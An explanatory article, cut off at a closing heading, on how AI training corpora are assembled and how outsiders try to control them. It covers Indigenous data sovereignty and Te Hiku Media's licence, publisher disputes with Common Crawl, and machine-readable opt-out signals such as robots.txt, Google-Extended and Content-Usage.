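# Outside control over AI training data: Indigenous data sovereignty, data trusts, opt-outs and publisher licences

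## How a training corpus is built and where outsiders can act

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a collection of text called a corpus. Corpora now run to trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Developers have mostly assembled them without asking the people who wrote the text or the people it describes.

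Some of those people want a say in how their data is used. Indigenous peoples claim a right, known as Indigenous data sovereignty, to govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge under their own laws. Website owners post machine-readable refusals, or opt-outs, which are legally binding in some places. Publishers sue AI companies or sell them licences. There are also proposals for data trusts, in which trustees would manage a group's data rights and owe the group a legal duty. Each approach applies at a particular stage of building a model.

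Outsiders can rarely see those points. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 such summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none. The lab's researchers give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ for usefulness, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C. The best evidence therefore comes from the few developers who publish nearly everything, including the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit that makes the Olmo models, and a Swiss public consortium that makes Apertus. The order of the steps seems fairly standard, since *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. But outsiders mostly don't know how much weight closed developers give to each source.

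### From web page to corpus

Suppose a local newspaper put an article on its website in 2019. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, makes a copy. Some developers run their own crawlers, but for general web text many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied publicly accessible pages for more than a decade and lets anyone download the results. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024.

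The newspaper has more control here than at any later step. It can post a refusal in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch, but the file is not binding unless a law makes it so. Common Crawl says that its crawler honours these files and does not go behind paywalls or log in to websites, and that it complies with removal requests made in good faith.

Publishers dispute this. PPC Land reports that an investigation in *The Atlantic* found millions of articles from subscription titles such as *The Economist* and the *New York Times* in the archive. Common Crawl has rejected as false the magazine's charge that it appeared to be lying to publishers. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a trade body for newspapers and magazines urged Common Crawl to honour removal requests from 20 publishers, including CNN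 and NBC. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, which represents many large US publishers, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June. The letter covers stored copies as well as future crawling. In the reply that Search Engine Journal quotes, Common Crawl says it acts promptly on requests but has never called removal "instantaneous or complete". By its own account, then, an article can stay in the archive for some time after the publisher asks for its removal. Deleting it from the archive also doesn't remove the copies that developers have already downloaded.

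A refusal also doesn't remove text that has already been collected. If the newspaper first refuses AI crawlers in 2024, that stops the next fetch but leaves the 2019 copy in place. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Apertus team applied refusals retroactively. The team took the million English and million non-English web domains that supply the most text, and looked up each reachable site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed its text from every snapshot back to 2013. They treated a site with no robots.txt as willing. The process removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the rest.

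However, this retroactive filtering covers only refusals in place by a fixed date. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 has a data cutoff of April 2026 but uses the same January 2025 list of refusals. A newspaper that began refusing in the spring of 2025 would not be on that list.

From here on, the developer decides nearly everything. Software first removes menus and boilerplate from the page, leaving the main text. This probably also removes any footer line that forbids AI training.

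Developers then filter the pages. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. They also dropped every page that their classifier did not recognise as English. These filters cut the corpus from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The language filter removes an article in Welsh, whatever its author wanted. The Apertus team, by contrast, kept text in 1,811 languages.

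Removing duplicates cut the Olmo pool again, to 9.7 billion documents. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained after filtering. The team then looked for near-copies, such as the same article on several domains under different headers, and kept only the most recent one in each cluster. A robots.txt refusal covers a web address, but the same article may appear at several. If the newspaper's own page is missing from the pool, a copy on an aggregator's site has no duplicate there to replace it, so it stays in.

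Finally, the team sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality. They scored quality with a classifier they had trained to prefer text resembling certain collections of explanations and chatbot conversations. It is unclear from this whose writing scores well. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training run, roughly one in eighty of those at the start.

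### Mixture weights

The developer must also decide how much each source counts. Ettinger and colleagues settled on this mix for pretraining:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
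| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The team used more code than was available by repeating it about three times. To find good proportions, they trained many very small models, each on a different mix, and measured how well each one predicted the text of a set of test tasks. They used the results to estimate how any other mix would do, then picked the one with the best predicted average, subject to a cap on repetition. The chosen web mix heavily favoured science and software. When they swapped in tests that stressed coding or mathematics, the procedure gave a different mix. The developer's choice of tests therefore strongly affects the proportions.

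The mixture has a simple form. Write P_k for the distribution of text in source k, meaning how likely any given passage is when one samples from that source, and w_k for its mixture weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model trains on

P = Σ w_k P_k

If the developer removes source k, the other weights add up to 1 − w_k. If the developer keeps the remaining sources in their old proportions, each weight w_i becomes w_i / (1 − w_k), so that the weights sum to 1 again.

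In an invented example, a corpus is 20% news, 50% forums and 30% encyclopedias. If all the news publishers refuse, forums rise to 50 / 80 = 62.5% of the corpus and encyclopedias to 30 / 80 = 37.5%. The forums' share grows by a quarter, although their operators didn't ask for more influence. If local politics makes up 30% of the news text, 2% of the forum text and 4% of the encyclopedia text, its share of the whole corpus falls from 8.2% to 2.75%.

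Removing a source changes the corpus in proportion to the source's weight and to how much it differs from the rest. If P is the original mixture, P_k the removed source, w_k its weight and P′ the mixture after removal, then P′ − P = w_k (P′ − P_k). Removing Wikipedia and Wikibooks from the Olmo mix would raise Common Crawl's share by about 0.03 percentage points, while removing Common Crawl would raise the share of academic PDFs from 13.6% to about 57%.

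Partial refusals are weaker than the formula suggests. If half the news publishers withdraw, the developer can use the other half's articles twice and keep the share of news at 0.2. The refusal then changes only which newspapers the model learns from. Such repetition is ordinary practice; Ettinger and colleagues repeated their best web text up to seven times.

### Training, and what comes after it

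Pretraining adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the corpus better. The trained model holds no copy of an article that can be deleted like a file, though it can sometimes recite passages. A developer can't easily promise much more than Swiss AI does in *Apertus v1.5 8B*, its public description of the smaller Apertus model. The team tries to meet deletion requests under data protection law by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year.

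Even that leaves a gap, because the new models continue training from the old ones, as *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the filter catches an article only in the second round, the article has already influenced the model in the first, and the sure way to undo this is to retrain from scratch without it.

The developer then post-trains the model, using chosen examples and preferences to set how it behaves. Outsiders usually have no part in this either, but the Apertus team did consult some. The team wrote a charter of eleven principles, such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control, and asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each one. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion said yes. A separate language model then scored answers from 1 to 9 on how well they fitted the charter when dealing with controversial topics, and the team trained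 Apertus towards the higher scores. The residents were approving a finished text, and few people would vote against clear and accurate answers, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how they would settle a hard case. Still, they had some say over the model's behaviour, though none over its corpus.

"Model values" refers to the stances and patterns of behaviour that a model shows consistently when tested. Researchers might ask a model the same moral question in fifty wordings and count the answers, since one odd reply does not establish a value. A consistent pattern does not show whether the model has inner experience. Experiments are needed to find out whether changing the corpus shifts such patterns.

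### What counts as control

Outsiders can try to keep text out of a training corpus, set conditions on its use, or get text in and raise its weight. Keeping text out is the easiest, since it needs only a signal and a developer who honours it.

Developers tend to leave out text that comes with conditions, because they have trillions of other tokens and dropping it is simpler than meeting the terms. The Apertus team, for example, used only permissively licensed datasets and left out those whose licences forbid commercial use or require that derived works carry the same licence. Developers can still meet some conditions while training on the text, however. The same team withheld about one token in fifty from the prediction task, which stops the model from learning long passages word for word.

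Outsiders can offer text by publishing a collection under an open licence, but the developer decides how much weight it gets in training. Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough tokens to matter at that scale, and kept small, valuable sources for a later stage of 100 billion tokens. A community archive of one billion tokens, used once, would make up 0.017% of their pretraining mix and 1% of that later stage. A group with a small archive would do better to ask the developer to include it in the later stage.

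Compensation is separate from control. A newspaper that sells a licence for articles already in the corpus earns money but leaves w_k unchanged. If a developer honours a site owner's refusal, the corpus changes, though the owner earns nothing. A contract can provide both compensation and control, but payment alone is not evidence that the model has changed.

Training also differs from retrieval, in which a system answers a question using documents it fetches when the question is asked. A newspaper might welcome retrieval, since the answer can link to its articles, and still refuse training. A block on retrieval can take effect at the next question, but a block on training doesn't take effect until the next model is trained.

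States, individuals and communities all make claims to "data sovereignty". States claim the right to control the internet within their borders and keep their residents' data there, an idea that *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces to a Chinese white paper of 2010. They now extend the idea to AI models. South Korean work on national models was spurred by GPT-4 describing the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. Individuals claim control only over data about themselves, and mostly pursue it through data protection law. The community claim dates back to at least 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada began to assert rights of ownership, control, access and possession over their data against the federal government.

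## Indigenous data sovereignty and training data

In 1998, First Nations in Canada claimed rights of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) over information about their communities. The claim grew out of a health survey and had nothing to do with AI. The survey's organisers wanted First Nations, rather than the federal government, to decide what happened to the answers. Under OCAP, a community collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns their personal information. It controls how others collect and use that information, and can access it wherever others keep it. Ideally, it also physically holds the data. Possession probably matters most in practice, because a community that holds the only copy doesn't have to rely on anyone else's promises.

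Data normally fall under the law of the country that hosts them. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) presents Indigenous data sovereignty as a challenge to that rule. On this view, a Māori tribe keeps its authority over records about it even when they are stored on a server in Virginia.

### The UN declaration, consent and the main sets of principles

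Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty usually base their legal case on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge, oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in them. A web corpus contains a good deal of this material. But the declaration is not a treaty and it addresses states rather than companies, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law unless a country has written the right into its own statutes.

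The declaration also refers to free, prior and informed consent, mostly for land, relocation and development projects, but also for cultural property that outsiders took without it. Advocates of data sovereignty extend the idea to data, so a community must be able to refuse the use of its data. For a corpus, "free" would mean that nobody pressures the community, for example by offering a language tool only in exchange for its archive. "Prior" means that the developer asks before training, and preferably before crawling. "Informed" means that the community knows what the model is for, who will use it and whether the developer will let anyone download it.

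An opt-out reverses this by treating silence as agreement. Whether consent comes before use matters more for training than for most other uses of data, because training is hard to undo.

In New Zealand the claim also rests on the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, which upholds Māori authority over taonga, or treasures. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, writes that Māori increasingly regard data as a modern taonga, a view that the national forum of tribal leaders shares. The Māori data sovereignty network, Te Mana Raraunga, published six principles in 2018, with 16 sub-principles under them:

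| Principle | Rough English | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga | Authority | Control over data, including where they are stored |
| Whakapapa | Relationships | A record of where data came from and in what context |
| Whanaungatanga | Obligations | The balance between individual and collective rights |
| Kotahitanga | Collective benefit | Gains for Māori, including skills and jobs |
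| Manaakitanga | Reciprocity | Respect, and free, prior and informed consent |
| Kaitiakitanga | Guardianship | Care of the data, and decisions about what stays restricted |

The best-known international principles are called CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network with members in about ten countries, published them in 2019 to complement FAIR, the principles scientists use to try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers properties of the data, such as whether a machine can find and read a file, and CARE adds considerations about the people the data describe and the purpose for which the data are used.

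Six years later, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance followed up with a communiqué, *CARE Directs Us Home*. It calls CARE a minimum standard for all Indigenous data and gives priority to a people's own rules where they exist. It also applies CARE to data that others collected in the past, which would include any Indigenous data in the corpora that developers already have.

### What CARE would ask of a corpus builder

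Suppose an AI developer's crawler finds a university website with transcripts of interviews that a linguist recorded with Māori elders in the 1970s. The developer wants to train on the transcripts and follow the CARE principles.

Collective benefit means that the community has to gain something as a community. A tool that understands the elders' dialect is a stronger case than a general chatbot that gets slightly better for everybody. Te Taka Keegan, who works on Māori voice technology at the University of Waikato, says in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) that much of the language's richness lies in its dialects and can disappear in a general, common Māori. The developer would therefore need speakers of the elders' dialect to test the model, since a good average score over a hundred languages would not show whether it understands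 that dialect.

Authority to control is harder, because the developer first has to know what data it has. Brown and colleagues write that New Zealand's universities have no means of tracking the Māori research data in their systems, and so don't know how much they hold. A company with billions of web pages has a much harder task. Sorting by language helps only a little. A University of Waikato report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, looked at the Māori part of C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, and found that the text was of poor quality and much of it was mislabelled as Māori.

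The movement's definition of Māori data also includes anything about Māori people, culture or environments, in any language. An English-only filter like the one on the Olmo corpus would remove the elders' words in te reo Māori, the Māori language, but keep what anthropologists wrote about them in English.

If the developer does find the transcripts, it has to work out whom to ask. Neither the university nor one elder's grandson can consent on the tribe's behalf, and several tribes may have a claim to the same interview.

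Responsibility means building a lasting relationship with the community, helping it develop its skills, and respecting its language and worldview. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the work involved. The research group, at Carleton University in Ottawa, had worked with an Inuit heritage society for over a decade. With Inuit partners, it developed a scheme of nine subject areas for finding Indigenous knowledge in research papers. They began with a workshop on muskoxen in January 2024 and were still revising the scheme by phone and video in December 2025. They then applied it to 417 documents, but the community's check of the results is not yet complete. No developer could review billions of web pages at that pace, but it could review the few sources it knows to be Indigenous this way.

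Finally, ethics covers harm as the community judges it, including harm from later uses. The Inuit partners asserted a right to control how others portray them when writing down their knowledge and language. The Carleton team's software therefore looks for passages that present Inuit as contributors to research or as passive subjects. A corpus builder who took this seriously would ask both who owns the linguist's notes and how they describe the elders. Leaving the material out isn't automatically ethical, because outsiders' accounts may then dominate.

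### Collective authority and copyright

A developer could satisfy copyright law and still fail every part of CARE. Copyright gives rights to whoever writes a work or makes a recording, and only for a limited time. The linguist or the university probably owns the tapes of the elders. The elders may have some rights in what they said, but the tribe has none. A story that an elder's people have passed down for two hundred years has no identifiable author, and any protection would have expired long ago. Copyright also protects wording, not ideas, so a developer can still train on an outsider's paraphrase of knowledge that a community shares only with certain people.

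The Library of Congress holds wax cylinders from 1890 on which an American anthropologist recorded members of the Passamaquoddy tribe. US copyright in recordings that old has expired, so copyright does not prevent anyone from training AI models on them.

New Zealand has discussed a remedy for decades. In 2011 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, recommended new legal protection for Māori knowledge. In 2024 Kukutai still described the lack of enforceable intellectual property rights as a formidable barrier. The country had no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act did not recognise collective privacy.

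Outside ownership can also make it harder for Indigenous groups to use recordings of their own people. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, wanted old radio recordings to help its speech recognition handle dialects better. The public broadcaster RNZ controlled the recordings, and the audiovisual archive Ngā Taonga looked after them. RNZ signed an agreement with Te Hiku in December 2023. That was probably enough under copyright law, but Ngā Taonga then talked to the tribes, online and in person.

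RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the resulting conditions. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings. Te Hiku receives only unrestricted material that RNZ has already broadcast, and may not rebroadcast it or use it for anything beyond the agreed purposes. The conditions also require a review of how well the tools handle dialect and names that have fallen out of use. The first batch came from a collection that was already open to the public, so the partners started with the least sensitive material. The collaboration was the first time RNZ had opened its archive for AI development.

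### Te Hiku Media and its licence

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, after years of activism and lawsuits over Māori broadcasting. Five iwi, or tribes, own it collectively. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers resolved that the station should nurture the region's own form of te reo and use new technology to keep it alive. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), written by the organisation under its full name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, tells this history. Going online also made practical sense because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region.

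By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of tape, much of it interviews with native speakers. Transcribing the tapes by hand was slow, so the team decided to teach a computer to do it. This required recordings paired with exact text, which the old tapes didn't have. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the team started by recording elders but did not get enough speech. The team also needed children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so it asked the public to read phrases aloud.

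In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that Te Hiku promised contributors they would still own the audio and it would look after the recordings as guardian. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist on the project, told the magazine that only a Māori organisation could have managed this. *Kaitiakitanga* (Duncan, Jones and colleagues, 2019), a talk about the project, also credits its success to Indigenous leadership. These sources are hardly neutral, and nobody ran the same campaign under a foreign company's name for comparison. Still, 310 hours in ten days is a lot for a small language, which suggests that asking people can bring in data that a crawler would never find.

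Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser by adapting an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation. It has since made a synthetic Māori voice; Kaituhi, which transcribes recordings; and Rongo, an app that corrects learners' pronunciation. Papa Reo, its largest project, lets other people's software use Te Hiku's language models. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives the recogniser's accuracy as 92% for te reo Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

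Te Hiku regards itself as the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the data, and not as their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence takes its name from the word for guardianship and comes in several versions:

| Version | Who is guardian of the data | What users may and may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo | Whoever submits the data | Use the tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values; no surveillance, tracking, mining of Māori data or building of Māori corpora |
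| Kaituhi | Whoever uploads the data | Transcribe recordings and share them within their own organisation; no building of Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo | Te Hiku, for speech that users share | Practise pronunciation; Te Hiku may use the shared speech to improve its own models |

Kukutai explains that anyone who wants access to Papa Reo must first sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also lets people who submit data decide whether Te Hiku may use that data to improve its services. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* bans users from building datasets. Without this ban, a company could run years of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts. In the Rongo version, Te Hiku Media commits to using learners' speech only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help to revive, preserve or promote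 the Māori language.

Open-source programmers may find this restrictive, but Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from free tools and data, so an open release mainly helps those who already have computers and engineers. Mahelona (2022), who leads much of Te Hiku's technical work, wrote in his workshop slides, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, that the licence aims to build Māori capability and return benefits to the community that the data came from.

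The licence has its own drawbacks. Te Hiku calls it a living document, reserves the right to change it, and judges whether a project fits Māori customs. A company's lawyers would probably advise against depending on terms like these. A Māori start-up with no ties to the five tribes faces the same uncertainty. Other groups need Te Hiku's approval to copy the licence's text, though some African language groups have written their own community licences.

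### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded.

The Papa Reo team replied with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison picked out its central questions on his blog (Willison (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*): where did the developers get their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make something from the data and release the result as open source? The Papa Reo team saw the open release as part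 of the problem, though many programmers would count it in OpenAI's favour. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, even if the developer later reaches an agreement with the people whose speech it used.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a public comment thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori on how others may use their data, and that it retrain and re-release every version of Whisper without the Māori audio. A reply pointed out that the model on that page was an English-only version and that the multilingual one was elsewhere. There was no obvious right place to send the request, since a public comment thread is not a procedure for withdrawing consent.

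Te Hiku also complains that the large companies' te reo is bad. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that the bigger problem was that proficient speakers were not involved in making these tools. More Māori speech would probably improve the pronunciation, but if the companies simply took it, Māori would have even less control. The Waikato report describes AI models' high proficiency in te reo as "a critical loss of sovereignty" over the language. A learner who only wants a patient tutor may disagree, but the position is consistent, because if a people should govern its language, a fluent model that it had no part in making is a bigger problem than a clumsy one.

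Te Hiku has not softened its position. Azin and colleagues note that it has turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings. Jones told a business forum in Melbourne in late October 2025 that there is "no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data" (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). That is plainly true for models of te reo but doubtful for large models in general, since Whisper would surely transcribe English about as well without 0.2% of its audio.

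Jones wants each community to keep control of its own data. He proposed a network of small, Indigenous-owned computing centres, running on renewable energy, where communities could process their language data themselves. Papa Reo's methods are also meant for other languages, such as Hawaiian and Samoan. Papa Reo's government funding covers seven years from 2020, so Te Hiku will soon need other funding.

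### Labels for material in other people's archives

Te Hiku holds its own recordings and can set terms for them, which the Passamaquoddy could not do with cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress. For such cases Local Contexts, an organisation founded in the United States, offers digital tags called Traditional Knowledge labels. A community writes its own conditions of access and use, and the archive attaches the label to the item's catalogue entry. The Passamaquoddy cylinders now have these labels.

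A related set of ten Biocultural labels covers research data on plants, animals and genes. One label indicates that the community has consent conditions, another that it is open to commercial use, and a third that several communities have rights in the same material. Kukutai reports that three Māori tribes have applied these labels to a national biodiversity database.

The labels have no legal force, but they show librarians and researchers who want to do the right thing what that is. Corpus builders don't seem to read them. The Olmo and Apertus teams don't describe any filtering step that checks for such labels, and no operator of a large AI crawler appears to have announced that it honours them. The usual process would probably remove the label anyway, since an archive tends to put an icon or a catalogue note in the part of the page that developers strip out. If the archive's robots.txt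 allows crawlers, a team like the one behind Apertus will treat the page as available, regardless of the label.

A developer could probably fix this by asking Local Contexts which collections carry labels, then either leaving those out or asking the communities for permission. The collections contain few pages compared with a web corpus, so the developer would lose very little by excluding them, but for the same reason has little commercial motive to do so.

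### Refusing and taking part

Indigenous technologists broadly agree that their peoples should govern their own data, but they disagree about how much to deal with the companies and governments that build AI.

At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, Māori technologist Amber Craig compared AI companies' use of Māori knowledge with the surveying and taking of Māori land (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). She argued that if Māori keep handing data to companies that don't care about them, the value will go overseas, and the companies will sell Māori their own knowledge and genealogy back. Her community at Papawai Marae, in the Wairarapa region, is working out how to recover data that others have taken about its land and water, and how to host that data on its own land. A few months before the summit, Māori experts had given similar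 warnings and called for stronger protections (Husband, 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0*).

Others emphasise participation. Dan Te Whenua Walker, a Māori technology leader, argues that Indigenous communities need to help shape AI and not merely consume it (Tukaki, *Who Owns the Future?*, 2026). An earlier article, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026), describes a new partnership that aims to build AI around tikanga, or Māori custom. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for the tribal leaders' forum, published an AI framework in October 2025 and urged government agencies to adopt it. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, said that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction" (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025).

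Hardly anyone proposes to do without the technology, so the disagreement is smaller than the slogans make it seem. Te Hiku won't sell its recordings, but it started from Mozilla's model and uses NVIDIA's software. Keegan's team at Waikato has made a model that speaks te reo in the voice of a woman named Katipa, but has not released it publicly. He is discussing guardianship with her three tribes because he thinks they should hold it "rather than the university". A New Zealand company has donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

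Money and hardware limit what a people can do alone. For the Waikato report, a team tested whether Māori could run models on their own terms, mostly using consumer graphics cards kept on campus. The team could not train a model from scratch, as Meta had done for Llama 3.1 with 16,000 specialised chips, so it could only adapt models that others had already trained.

The results were often poor. One model wrote "tngata" for tāngata, the word for people, because it had learned from English and could not produce the long vowel. Another, asked in Māori what school is good for, began to answer and then kept repeating the word "momo". The team also lacked good Māori examples of questions and answers, so it produced some with Google Translate. As a result, a project meant to give Māori control over their language in AI was training its models partly on Google's version of te reo. Open models have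 improved a great deal since then, and the gap in quality is probably much smaller now, but the dependence on someone else's pretraining remains.

The Sámi, whose homeland stretches across northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and part of Russia, have worked more through public institutions. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's list of local rules includes the Sámi Ownership and Data Access principles, along with ethical guidelines for research in Finland and for health research in Norway. UiT The Arctic University of Norway and the Norwegian Sámi Parliament maintain a shared collection of Sámi texts and open only part of it to the public. This gives Sámi institutions some control over a corpus that language tools need. That control doesn't extend to Sámi news sites or other pages on the open web, which crawlers can still copy.

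### Principles without enforcement

Principles that nobody can enforce seem to have little effect on web crawlers. CARE had existed for three years when OpenAI released Whisper. The labels depend on goodwill, and the Kaitiakitanga licence binds only the people who sign it, whereas crawlers collect data without anyone signing. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project forbids unauthorised mining of its dictionaries, but found that someone had extracted its data and placed them in AI repositories. Azin and colleagues write that the project demanded their deletion. Such a demand works only if the repository agrees or the project has a legal claim.

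The principles have more effect on institutions that hold Indigenous data and care about their standing with the people concerned. Ngā Taonga's talks with the tribes led to conditions on the RNZ recordings. The Carleton researchers needed a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute as well as their university's ethics approval. Universities, archives and funding bodies can write such requirements into contracts and refuse access to anyone who won't accept them. Refusal can be effective because much of the best Indigenous-language material is in their collections and not on the open web.

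Keeping possession of data also restricts its use without outside enforcement. OpenAI could not have trained on Te Hiku's 310 hours unless Te Hiku had handed them over or left them where a crawler could reach them. But in its history of the project, Te Hiku warns that people who hold data back for fear of exploitation may end up keeping it from the community itself, which stops the language from passing to the next generation.

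Most members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside their home region, and many use Facebook and YouTube, so Te Hiku puts a great deal online. It argues that Indigenous people give up their rights in material they upload to such platforms, because Google's terms, for example, let the company make new works from what users upload. In 2021 Te Hiku released its own app, Whare Kōrero, where each tribal station decides what to share and how. It still uses the big platforms to direct people to the app.

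## How a website refuses AI training, and who sets the signal

A newspaper or an online shop publishes its text on the web, so it can't refuse a company by withholding the text, as Te Hiku can with its recordings. It can only attach a machine-readable refusal and hope that whoever runs the crawler acts on it. Site owners now have at least five ways to write one, and many of their sites carry a refusal that someone else wrote.

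### Blocking crawlers by name

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994 to regulate the growing number of web robots. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, explain that the big search engines followed it voluntarily because it benefited both them and the websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a formal version in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. Its standards are also voluntary, and Chang and He note that smaller or malicious bots often ignore the file.

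The file sits at a fixed address on the site and consists of groups. Each group names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. These two lines ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay off the entire site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

An asterisk instead of a name addresses every crawler that doesn't have its own group. Few owners want to block all of these, because that would shut out search engines too, so they list AI crawlers one at a time. The list is out of date as soon as a company launches a new crawler, and many lists are short even before that. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) studied 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found that 20% to 42% of the sites that block AI crawlers by name, depending on the country, list only those of a single operator.

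Google-Extended looks like another crawler in the lines that Stan Ventures, a marketing company, recommends to site owners:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

But no crawler has that name. Google's usual crawlers still fetch the pages for Search, and the two lines are a request that Google not use them for training its Gemini models or for "grounding", the industry's word for retrieval. The lines don't affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI answers within Google Search (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). Owners who block GPTBot can check their server logs to see whether it stayed away, but those who block Google-Extended have to trust Google to comply, because it fetches the pages in either case.

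### Refusing a use

Several newer signals also concern what happens to the text after someone has fetched it. The TDM Reservation Protocol takes its name from text and data mining, which EU copyright law permits unless the rightholder has reserved the right. A site can make the reservation in a separate file, in a page's code, or in the header that its server sends along with each page:

```
tdm-reservation: 1
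```

The 1 means that text and data mining rights are reserved, and a 0 means they are not. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's standards, finished the protocol in May 2024, but it is not on track to become an official standard. Very few websites use it. Lawenda found such files refusing text and data mining on at most 173 domains in any one country.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for many other sites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. They go in robots.txt:

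```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A website owner who posts this line allows search engines and refuses AI training, but doesn't specify whether AI assistants may use the pages in their answers. The line works only if the crawler's operator has written software to read it. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that Google's robots.txt parser drops lines it doesn't recognise.

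The IETF has had a working group on AI preferences for almost two years. Its own format comes from Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, who work at Google and Mozilla. A site could write:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y
```

Here the owner lets crawlers fetch every page but refuses AI training on all pages except those under /ai-ok/. Allow and Disallow cover which pages crawlers may fetch, and Content-Usage covers how they may use the copies. A server can also send the same preference in the HTTP header of each page.

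This version of the draft expired on 1 May 2026. In August, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* listed no deployments beyond the authors' own demonstrations. A companion draft that defines the terms has also progressed slowly. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, writes that the group has nearly settled the meaning of "AI training" and has provisionally agreed on "search", but is still arguing about retrieval and related uses.

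### The shared token of October 2026

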